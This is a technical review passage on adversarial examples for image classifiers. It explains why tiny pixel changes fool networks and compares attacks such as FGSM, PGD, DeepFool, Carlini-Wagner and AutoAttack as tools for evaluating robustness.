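The researchers then tried a model that is far from linear, a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only about images near a stored centre. FGSM at ε = 0.25 still fooled it on 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. When given pure Gaussian noise, the maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of the images, softmax regression did so for 59.8%, and the RBF network for none. These results fit the linear explanation well, because linear scores keep growing as an image moves away from the data. However, they are better evidence about confidence than about accuracy, because the RBF network still misclassified more than half of the attacked digits. RBF networks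 also generalise poorly, and the researchers could not get deeper versions to fit the training data while resisting attack.

In a later test with similarly mixed results, *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues tried to reduce linearity with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Stronger decay clearly lowered confidence on attacked images, but the results for accuracy were inconclusive. Weight decay may be a poor way to test the effect of linearity. Halving every weight and bias of a linear classifier halves its scores, which lowers its confidence, but the decision boundary does not move and the classifier is still just as linear.

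### What errors in noise say about distance

If a boundary is flat, the error rate in random noise determines how far away it is. Ford and colleagues consider many noisy copies of one image, made with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ per pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. A copy crosses the boundary when this part exceeds the distance d. If a share μ of the copies cross,

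d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, so noise of 0.1 puts the boundary at an L2 distance of 0.23. On a 784-pixel image the noise vector itself has a length of about 0.1 × 28 = 2.8. It is twelve times as long as the shortest change that fools the classifier, but nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary.

The formula uses the error rate for a single image, so the 5% that Szegedy and colleagues measured with noise of 0.3 can't go into it. That figure combines results from many digits, some of which probably lie much closer to a boundary than others.

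If the decision boundary is flat, it moves away from the original image only slowly as the classifier's error rate on noisy copies falls. At σ = 0.1, lowering the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a thousand raises the distance to the boundary from 0.23 to 0.31, and lowering it to one in a million raises the distance to 0.48. The error rate would have to fall to about one in 10¹⁷² for the nearest error to be as far away as a typical noisy copy.

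This arithmetic also explains why training on noise did so little for the maxout networks. Even if the training had left only one noisy copy in a million misread at σ = 0.25, a flat boundary could still be just 1.2 from the digit, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 can move a digit by up to 7. Noise training does help somewhat against smaller changes. Ford and colleagues trained networks for colour photographs on noise with standard deviations of up to 0.4, and the networks became moderately more resistant to small adversarial changes.

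Ford and colleagues tested whether real boundaries behave like flat ones, using networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts, but the agreement is rough for individual images. For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. For one ImageNet image, the formula predicted 0.246. A targeted attack found an error at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

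They also found that the formula fails for an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. This network resists small L∞ changes far better than an ordinary one, yet its accuracy in noise of 0.3 was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Its response to the pixels is too far from linear for the formula to hold. The formula therefore describes standard models but can fail for a network trained to resist attack.

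For a standard model on MNIST, there is evidence of a nearly flat boundary from an experiment with changes that are partly random and partly chosen. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, picked m random directions in the space of images and let the attacker search only for combinations of those. With n pixels and a flat boundary, the smallest successful change should be about √(n/m) times as long as the smallest change without the restriction. They tested this on LeNet, an early convolutional network:

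- With 196 directions, a quarter of the full 784, the predicted ratio is 2, and the measured average matched it.
- With 49 directions the predicted ratio is 4, and the measured average was 1% higher.
- With about 8 directions the predicted ratio is 10, and the measured average was 5% higher, although individual digits varied widely.

An attacker who controls only 49 random directions out of 784 thus needs a change 4 times as long as the best one, while pure noise must be roughly 28 times as long. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise.

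### Do more pixels make it worse?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the problem grows with the size of the image. If the average weight stays the same, the attacker's shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while ε does not need to grow. Tanay and Griffin replied that the score w·x grows in the same proportion, so the attacker gains nothing from a larger image. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, to tell 3s from 7s. They then trained another on the digits enlarged to 200 × 200, about 50 times as many pixels. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

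The objection refutes the claim that extra pixels alone bring the boundary closer, but it doesn't affect the comparison with random noise. With 40,000 pixels, the maximum advantage of chosen signs over random ones rises from a factor of 28 to a factor of 200, even if the chosen change must be as large per pixel as before.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, correct the original argument in a different way. Training normally starts from random weights whose size is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit. For a single unit with 784 inputs and weights of size 1/28, an attack with ε = 0.1 shifts the output by 2.8. With 40,000 inputs and weights of size 1/200, it shifts the output by 20. If the signs of the changes are random instead, the typical shift is 0.1 in both cases. The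 attack's shift therefore still grows with the number of inputs, but in proportion to √n, which is slower than Goodfellow and colleagues had said.

They proved that the same growth holds for untrained networks of many designs, then tested it in trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the sum of the absolute derivatives, ‖g‖₁, grew with √n, and the networks became easier to fool.

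The SVM experiment also enlarged existing images but found no such effect, probably because the SVM had learned smooth weights that formed nearly the same picture at both sizes, so its score grew along with the attacker's shift. An ordinary convolutional network is not constrained to use the copied pixels this way. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' results support this explanation: the dependence on image size disappeared when they trained strongly enough against attacks.

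Images that gain real detail at higher resolution also show the effect. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the mean squared change that an untargeted attack needed on one set of images fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The study does not establish whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the images or the networks.

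### Tilted boundaries

A linear classifier isn't necessarily vulnerable to adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM gave almost no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel on the right. The smallest change that moves an image to the decision boundary turns its right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes. Linearity is therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples, and an explanation must also account for the weights.

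Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that images of digits vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can put a large weight on a direction in which the images hardly vary without changing its answers on real digits. Suppose that one measurement, u, is +1 for 7s and −1 for 3s, and that another, v, is unrelated to the digit and stays within about 0.01 of zero. If the classifier's score is u, its boundary is at a distance of 1 from both classes. If the score is u + 10v, the extra term is at most about 0.1 on real digits, so every answer stays the same, but the distance to the boundary falls to 1/√(1² + 10²), or about 0.1. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. An attacker can then cross the boundary with a small change, almost entirely in v.

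Tilting explains why the boundary can be so close, but it doesn't by itself explain why noise fails to cross it. Random noise slightly longer than 0.1 would often cross if there were only two measurements. With 784 pixels, most of the noise points in directions that don't lead toward the boundary, as in the flat-boundary calculation.

Tanay and Griffin looked for tilting on MNIST by training the SVM on 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation, which limits how closely the classifier can fit the training data. They measured the angle between its weights and the weights of a simple reference classifier that compares each image with the average 3 and the average 7. The angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and about 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. Below that strength, training error approached zero, test error rose,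 and the weights began to look like random noise and to favour directions in which the digits vary little. Each digit's mirror image across the boundary, which the classifier assigns to the other class with equal confidence, also moved closer to the original.

On this evidence, the most extreme weakness of a linear classifier is a form of overfitting, and proper regularisation avoids it. This remedy depends on working directly with pixel values. When the researchers rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, the best SVM had a test error of 1.2%, but its angle was about 86 degrees. With PCA whitening, another standard rescaling, the test error was 1.5%, but a change of length 10⁻¹⁸ could fool the classifier, and at that distance random noise works as well as a chosen change.

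Tanay and Griffin hypothesise that adversarial examples for deep networks come from a curved version of the same tilting. They base this mainly on the similar, noise-like appearance of the changes, and say they don't know how to regularise a deep network to prevent it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt. However, not all adversarial examples lie in directions where the data don't vary. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work that found some among images that look like natural data, so an explanation based only on those directions must be incomplete.

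### Why would training produce such weights?

For a linear classifier, the smallest ε that fools it on a given digit is the score's margin divided by ‖w‖₁. Ordinary training raises the margin on the training digits but has no term that keeps ‖w‖₁ small relative to that margin. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides from a university reading group, made a similar point soon after the discovery of adversarial examples: training on a finite set of images doesn't reward a network for behaving smoothly around them. This explains why training can produce large gradients, but not why it does so regularly.

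Part of the answer, according to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, is that the large gradients are present from the start and training fails to remove them everywhere. They trained CIFAR-10 networks and found that the average size of the input gradient almost completely determined how easy a network was to fool, whichever of several training methods they used. As training went on, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. Training after the loss had reached its minimum slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images but made the networks considerably less robust. They suggest that away from the training images, the networks return towards the gradients they had at the beginning. Their proofs cover only untrained networks, so the explanation for trained ones rests on experiments.

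Researchers also disagree about whether standard classifiers are too flexible or not flexible enough. Tanay and Griffin blame overfitting, while Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, blame classifiers that are too inflexible for the task. Results from the linear softmax classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues give some support to both views. Raising the penalty on the weights from 0.0001 to 0.01 and then to 1 increased the distortion needed to fool the classifiers from 0.062 to 0.1 and then to 0.14 per pixel, as one would expect if they had been overfitting. But test error also rose, from 7.4% to 9.4% and then to 20%, so a linear classifier could become harder to fool only by misclassifying more digits.

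## How do stronger attacks find smaller changes?

At ε = 0.25, FGSM can move a digit by an L2 distance of up to 7. Carlini and Wagner needed an average distance of only 1.76 to make an ordinary network read a digit as another digit picked at random. Attacks that find such small changes also use gradients, but they keep recomputing them as the image changes.

### Searching with L-BFGS

The first of these attacks is older than FGSM. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest change that makes a network output a chosen wrong digit t. Because the predicted class changes too abruptly for an optimiser to follow, they replaced the condition "the network outputs t" with a penalty:

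minimise c‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, t) subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Here L is the cross-entropy loss with t in place of the true label, so lowering it raises the probability the network assigns to t. The constant c sets the weight on distance. If c is very large, the best solution leaves the digit almost unchanged and the attack fails, while a very small c lets the attack succeed but changes the digit more than necessary. The researchers therefore repeated the search with different values of c and kept the smallest change that worked.

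Each search used a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The method would find the shortest change exactly if the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, but a neural network's loss isn't convex, so the result is an approximation.

The repeated searches make the L-BFGS attack slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, timed it on a laptop at more than 4 seconds per digit for LeNet, compared with 0.02 seconds for FGSM. At those speeds, attacking the 10,000 MNIST test digits would take over 11 hours with L-BFGS and less than four minutes with FGSM.

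### Taking many small steps

FGSM is fast because it computes the gradient once, but that gradient can become a poor guide before the step ends. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept the sign rule and took many small steps instead of one large one:

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(gₙ))

Here gₙ is the input gradient at the current image xₙ, and α is the step size. The attack starts from the original image and, after each step, clips every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. Kurakin and his co-authors called this the basic iterative method, while other researchers call it the iterative gradient sign method.

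A small example shows how it can succeed where FGSM fails. Suppose that only two pixels matter, both mid-grey, and that M is the logit of the true digit minus the largest other logit. The prediction is correct as long as M is positive. One hidden unit makes M bend:

M = 0.2 − δ₁ − 0.5δ₂ + 0.8 · max(0, δ₁ + δ₂ − 0.25)

At the original image the hidden unit is off, and raising either pixel lowers M. With ε = 0.3, FGSM raises both pixels by 0.3. This turns the unit on, M ends at 0.03, and the prediction is still correct. The iterative method with α = 0.1 takes this path:

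| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.06 |

After two steps the unit is on, and adding ink to the second pixel now raises M. The third step therefore lowers that pixel and raises the first again, which makes the prediction wrong. The fourth step would take δ₁ to 0.4, but clipping returns it to 0.3.

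Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM with the iterative method on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using iterative steps of one grey level out of 255. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest values of ε, but accuracy then hardly changed until ε reached 32 grey levels. The iterative method reduced accuracy more at every ε below 48. In their explanation, FGSM adds noise of size ε to the whole image, so a larger ε mostly destroys the picture, whereas small steps can find a finer pattern.

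### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues pointed out that the iterative method is a form of PGD. Their version starts from a random point in the allowed region, so repeated runs can explore different parts of it. With their MNIST settings, the attack works as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3 to each pixel, then clip the image to the range 0 to 1.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current image.
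3. Move each pixel by 0.01 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Bring any pixel that is more than 0.3 from its original value back to that limit, and clip again to the range 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken 40 steps.

In code, this is the FGSM function inside a loop, with an extra `clamp` to keep each pixel within the budget. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by 0.4, which is enough to cross the whole allowed range of a blank pixel (0 to 0.3) or a fully inked one (0.7 to 1). A mid-grey pixel has a range of 0.6, so forty steps may not be enough if it starts near the wrong end, but MNIST has few such pixels.

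A search that climbs the loss step by step can stop at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss although a higher point exists elsewhere. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image were very similar, with no extreme outliers, but the end points were about as far apart as two random points in the region would be. PGD had therefore reached many different maxima of nearly the same height.

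The researchers conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much better maxima than PGD does, though they acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist. Runs that reach similar losses can still produce different predictions when an image is close to the decision boundary. On a network they had trained to resist PGD, accuracy was 93.2% under a single 40-step run and 90.4% when the attacker kept the best of 20 runs. The 100,000 runs all used the same loss function and step rule, so a weakness in either would have affected all of them.

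### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

Each run of PGD tests whether the attack can fool the network within a fixed budget, ε. To find the smallest budget that works, PGD has to be run again with other values of ε. DeepFool, a method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, directly estimates the distance from an image to the decision boundary.

For a linear classifier with score s = w·x + b, the boundary is flat and the shortest path to it is a straight line at right angles:

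δ = −(s/‖w‖₂²) · w

The four-pixel classifier in the FGSM example had weights 3, −2, 1 and −1 and gave the image a score of 0.9. Since ‖w‖₂² = 15, the formula gives changes of −0.18, +0.12, −0.06 and +0.06. Their L2 length is 0.23, compared with 0.4 for the FGSM step at ε = 0.2 before clipping. The third pixel was already blank, so it would fall to −0.06, which isn't a valid value. The published DeepFool algorithm has no clipping step to prevent this.

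DeepFool treats each logit as a linear function near the current image. It estimates the distance to each of the nine other digits' boundaries by dividing the gap between that digit's logit and the predicted digit's logit by the length of the gap's gradient. It then moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients, and repeats until the prediction changes. It multiplies the total change by 1.02 because the steps often end exactly on the boundary. To work with the L∞ norm instead, it divides the gap by the sum of the absolute derivatives and moves every pixel by the same amount.

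Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors report that this usually takes fewer than three rounds. They compared DeepFool with the two earlier attacks on LeNet and on a fully connected network, giving each L2 length as a fraction of the length of the image itself:

| Attack | LeNet: relative L2 length | LeNet: time per digit | Fully connected: relative L2 length | Fully connected: time per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
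| FGSM | 1.0 | 20 ms | 0.39 | 10 ms |
| L-BFGS | 0.25 | over 4 s | 0.12 | over 2 s |
| DeepFool | 0.20 | 110 ms | 0.11 | 50 ms |

The comparison between DeepFool and FGSM exaggerates FGSM's disadvantage. FGSM used a single ε for all digits, chosen so that it fooled 90% of them, and the digits that were hardest to fool determined its size. DeepFool could change each digit by a different amount. The comparison with L-BFGS doesn't have this problem, and there DeepFool found slightly shorter changes and was at least 35 times as fast. DeepFool is still a greedy method that takes whichever step looks best at the time, so it isn't guaranteed to find the shortest change.

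### Changing only a few pixels

L-BFGS, PGD and DeepFool usually spread their changes over much of the image. The saliency-map attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) instead changes only a few pixels, staying within a limit on their number (an L0 limit), and uses the derivatives of the individual logits to choose them.

The attack searches for pixels where adding ink raises the logit of the target digit t and lowers the sum of the other nine logits. It scores a pixel by multiplying the sizes of these two effects. Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs. For example, suppose one pixel raises the target's logit at a rate of 5 but raises the others at a total rate of 0.1. A second pixel lowers the target's logit at a rate of 0.5 and the others at a total rate of 6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they raise the target's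 logit at a rate of 4.5 and lower the others at a total rate of 5.9. The attack sets the best pair to full ink, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the network outputs t or the attack reaches a limit on the number of pixels.

The researchers tried to make the network misread each of 30,000 digits as each of the nine other digits, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. The attack succeeded in 97.1% of attempts, and the successful attempts changed an average of 32 pixels. Removing ink instead of adding it worked only 64.7% of the time. Digits were hardest to turn into a 1 or a 7 and easiest to turn into a 0, 8 or 9.

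These changes are easy to see because they turn blank pixels fully black or white, depending on how the digit is displayed. In an online test, people correctly named 95% of the unmodified digits, about 90% of those with fewer than 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more. The average successful change is 32 pixels, or 4% of the image, well below the 14.29% threshold.

Choosing pairs takes more computation as images grow. A digit image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels. For ImageNet photographs, Carlini and Wagner estimated about 2³⁶ operations per step and could not run the attack. The attack also never reverses a choice, so a pair changed early on stays changed even if later changes make it unnecessary.

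### The Carlini and Wagner attacks

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner returned to the original search for the shortest change and tested each of its parts separately. Their purpose was to break defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped earlier attacks. The main attack uses the L2 norm and solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The function f is the logit margin:

f = max(zₘ − zₜ, −κ)

Here zₜ is the logit of the target digit and zₘ is the largest of the other nine logits. Suppose an image of a 7 gets its highest logit, 9, for "7" and a logit of 4 for "2", and the target is 2. Then f = 5, which is the gap the attack has to close. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the target's logit catches up and stays at zero if it rises further, so the attack can then improve only by making the change smaller. A larger κ requires the target's logit to lead by that amount, which produces more confident mistakes.

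#### Keeping the pixels valid

The attack must also keep each pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step can disrupt optimisers that use momentum, because the next step starts from an image the optimiser did not choose. Clipping inside f creates flat regions, where a pixel far above 1 has a derivative of zero and gets no signal to come back. Carlini and Wagner avoided both problems by introducing a new variable wᵢ for each pixel:

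xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the optimiser can change wᵢ freely and still get a valid pixel. A completely blank or fully inked pixel would need an infinite wᵢ, so they used a factor slightly larger than ½. In their tests, this substitution mattered less than the choice of f. With the logit margin and a random target, clipping after each step gave changes about 2% shorter than tanh did, and clipping inside f gave changes 18% longer.

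#### Choosing c

In this formula c multiplies the classification term, so a larger c favours success over keeping the change short. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but above 1 the changes grew longer. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest c that worked, using 20 rounds of binary search in their comparison of objectives. Each round ran 10,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each variable. This took 200,000 gradient computations for one digit and one target, compared with 40 for a run of PGD. The smallest working c gave a change within 5% of the best they could find for 70% of the images, and within 30% for 98%.

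#### Why not cross-entropy?

Most earlier attacks used cross-entropy. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, cross-entropy produced changes 25 to 29% longer than the logit margin did, depending on how they chose the target. They attribute the difference to softmax. Along the straight line from a digit to an adversarial example, the logits change almost linearly, so the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat around the original digit and steep near the decision boundary. They measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original digit and one half at the nearest adversarial example.

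No single value of c, the weight on the attack loss, suits both ends of such a curve. A c large enough to start the search is about a million times too large near the boundary. The distance term then has almost no influence, and the optimiser follows the fastest route to the target even if it is a long one. The slope of the logit margin stays about the same throughout the search, so one c can balance the margin against the distance term.

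This explanation fits objectives that use the probability itself better than it fits cross-entropy. The derivative of −ln pₜ with respect to the target's logit is pₜ − 1, which is close to −1 when pₜ is close to zero, so the logarithm removes most of the flatness at the start. Consistent with this, with the tanh substitution and a random target, cross-entropy succeeded on every image, while three objectives that used probabilities without a logarithm succeeded on only 44 to 55%. Cross-entropy's perturbations may be longer partly because the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the target, so the optimiser can continue past the boundary, whereas the logit margin stops falling at zero.

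#### Versions for the other norms

The L0 attack first runs the L2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then finds the pixel whose change contributed least to the result, restores its original value, and fixes it there. It repeats these steps with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack no longer succeeds. The saliency-map attack works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding them.

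The L∞ norm causes a different difficulty because it depends only on the largest change. An optimiser can shrink the change to one pixel while the change to another grows, then reverse the two and make no progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, which they lowered by 10% each time the attack kept every change below it.

### Comparing the distances

Carlini and Wagner compared these attacks on 1,000 test digits, using an undefended convolutional network with 99.5% accuracy on clean images. For FGSM and the iterative method, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each digit. The table gives the average size of the changes over successful attacks, with L0 sizes in pixels.

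| Attack | Norm | Success, random target | Size, random target | Size, easiest target | Size, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ | 42% | 0.26 | 0.22 | never succeeded |
| Iterative gradient sign | L∞ | 100% | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Carlini and Wagner | L∞ | 100% | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| DeepFool (untargeted) | L2 | – | – | 2.11 | – |
| Carlini and Wagner | L2 | 100% | 1.76 | 1.36 | 2.60 |
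| Saliency map (logits) | L0 | 100% | 56 | 20 | 180 |
| Carlini and Wagner | L0 | 100% | 16 | 8.5 | 33 |

For the L∞ norm, most of the improvement comes from taking more than one step. FGSM reached a random target on fewer than half of the digits at any ε, and its average change of 0.26 counts only the successes. The iterative method reached the target every time with an average change of 0.19. The Carlini and Wagner attack reduced this only to 0.16 and took about ten times as long, which helps explain why PGD remained popular for L∞ tests.

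The gains are larger for the other two norms. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack had to change 16 pixels, about 2% of the image, where the saliency-map attack had to change 56. For the easiest target class, their L2 attack made changes 36% smaller than DeepFool's.

The average L2 length of 1.76 is a quarter of 7, the maximum for an FGSM change at ε = 0.25. If clipping cancels about 43% of the pixel changes, as measurements on MNIST suggest, the FGSM length falls to about 5.3, still three times 1.76. An unclipped FGSM change of length 1.76 would have an ε of only 0.06. Inkawhich's network still classified 96.3% of digits correctly at ε = 0.05, so a change of this length fools a network far more often when the attacker chooses how to distribute it across the pixels.

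Szegedy and colleagues had used L-BFGS three years earlier to find changes with average lengths of 1.6 and 1.8, but their networks were small, fully connected and less accurate, and so may have been easier to fool. Attacks can be compared fairly only on the same network, so these results don't show that L-BFGS was as good.

### AutoAttack

Even with stronger attacks, evaluations remained unreliable at first, because researchers who proposed a defence usually chose the attack, step size and number of steps themselves. A poor choice made the defence look better than it was. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found such errors even in papers that had tried to follow published guidelines. They blamed ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy.

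Cross-entropy fails on the kind of overconfident network that also stops FGSM, where every derivative rounds to zero. Multiplying all the logits by 100 can produce this effect without changing a single prediction. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − zₘ)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

z_y is the logit of the true digit, zₘ is the largest logit among the other digits, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest of all ten. For the earlier image of a 7, with logits of 9 for "7", 4 for "2" and 3 for "9", the ratio is −(9 − 4)/(9 − 3) = −0.83. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio becomes positive when the prediction is wrong.

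Auto-PGD removes the need to pick a step size by hand. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and checks its progress at set points. In a 100-step run, the first checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, the attack halves its step and continues from the best image found so far.

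AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two attacks of other kinds:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which accepts any wrong class.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, which tries nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, the method introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to each of nine wrong classes. Like DeepFool, it approximates that boundary as flat.
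- Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses only the network's output scores.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using all four matters because each attack can fail badly by itself. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under Auto-PGD with targeted DLR. Another kept its full clean accuracy of 79.28% under FAB but had only 18.50% under the four attacks together.

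Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 defended models. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The exception differed by only 0.03 points, and its designers had tested it with 180 restarts of PGD. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Its fixed settings removed one source of error and made results from different groups comparable.

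### Which attacks do evaluators use now?

AutoAttack is still the usual test of defended image classifiers in 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) names AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic checks that the attacks have converged, and variety of methods.

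PGD alone still overestimates robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of defended ImageNet classifiers under 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. In eleven of these comparisons, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack. The choice of attack can also change which classifier looks better. One classifier scored 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while another scored 46.0% and 43.1%.

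Some researchers shorten the test to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and reduces the steps from 100 to 40, which raises the reported accuracy by about 0.5%. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) mentions the Minimum-Margin Attack as another way to get reliable estimates with much less computation.

The older attacks also remain in use. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, runs FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD for the L∞ norm, and the Carlini and Wagner attack and DeepFool for the L2 norm. The simpler attacks are often enough to fool an undefended digit classifier. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison, the iterative method needed an average L∞ change of 0.14 for the easiest target, less than half the usual budget of 0.3.

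Even a well-chosen attack can give misleading results if its code is faulty. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, limiting each to the same number of forward and backward passes. They found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave significantly different results. Many implementations also return the last image they reach instead of the best one they found.

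In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) question relying on one fixed ensemble of attacks, such as AutoAttack, at one budget (ε). AutoAttack's result doesn't show how close it came to the true worst case, and a model that does well at one ε may do badly at another. They built ensembles from attacks that look for the smallest change, as DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attacks do, so that one run gives an accuracy estimate for every budget. Of 13 defended models that they had not used to choose the attacks, the new ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 under the L2 norm and on up to 10 under L∞. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε in AutoAttack's tests, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking.

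## Can the classifier be fooled without its weights?

PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attacks all compute gradients from the network's weights. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can keep the weights secret and return only an answer for each image. An attacker may then see the classifier's probabilities, only its final label, or nothing useful at all. An undefended digit classifier can be fooled in all three cases, and the pixel changes need not be much larger than those made by an attacker who has the weights. The main disadvantage is the number of images the attacker has to submit.

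### Transfer from one network to another

An attacker who can't query the target can attack a different network and hope that the same images fool the target too. This is called transfer, and Szegedy and colleagues discovered it along with adversarial examples. For each of six MNIST classifiers, they found changes just large enough to fool it on every training digit, then tested the other five on the altered digits. Five of the six were the softmax classifiers and the 100-unit and 200-unit networks from their distortion measurements. The sixth was a softmax classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The table gives each classifier's error rate, with unmodified digits in the first row. The number after "Softmax" is the weight penalty.

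| Changes made for | Size per pixel | Softmax, 0.0001 | Softmax, 0.01 | Softmax, 1 | 100-unit | 200-unit | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Softmax, 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Softmax, 0.01 | 0.1 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Softmax, 1 | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
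| 100-unit | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-unit | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |

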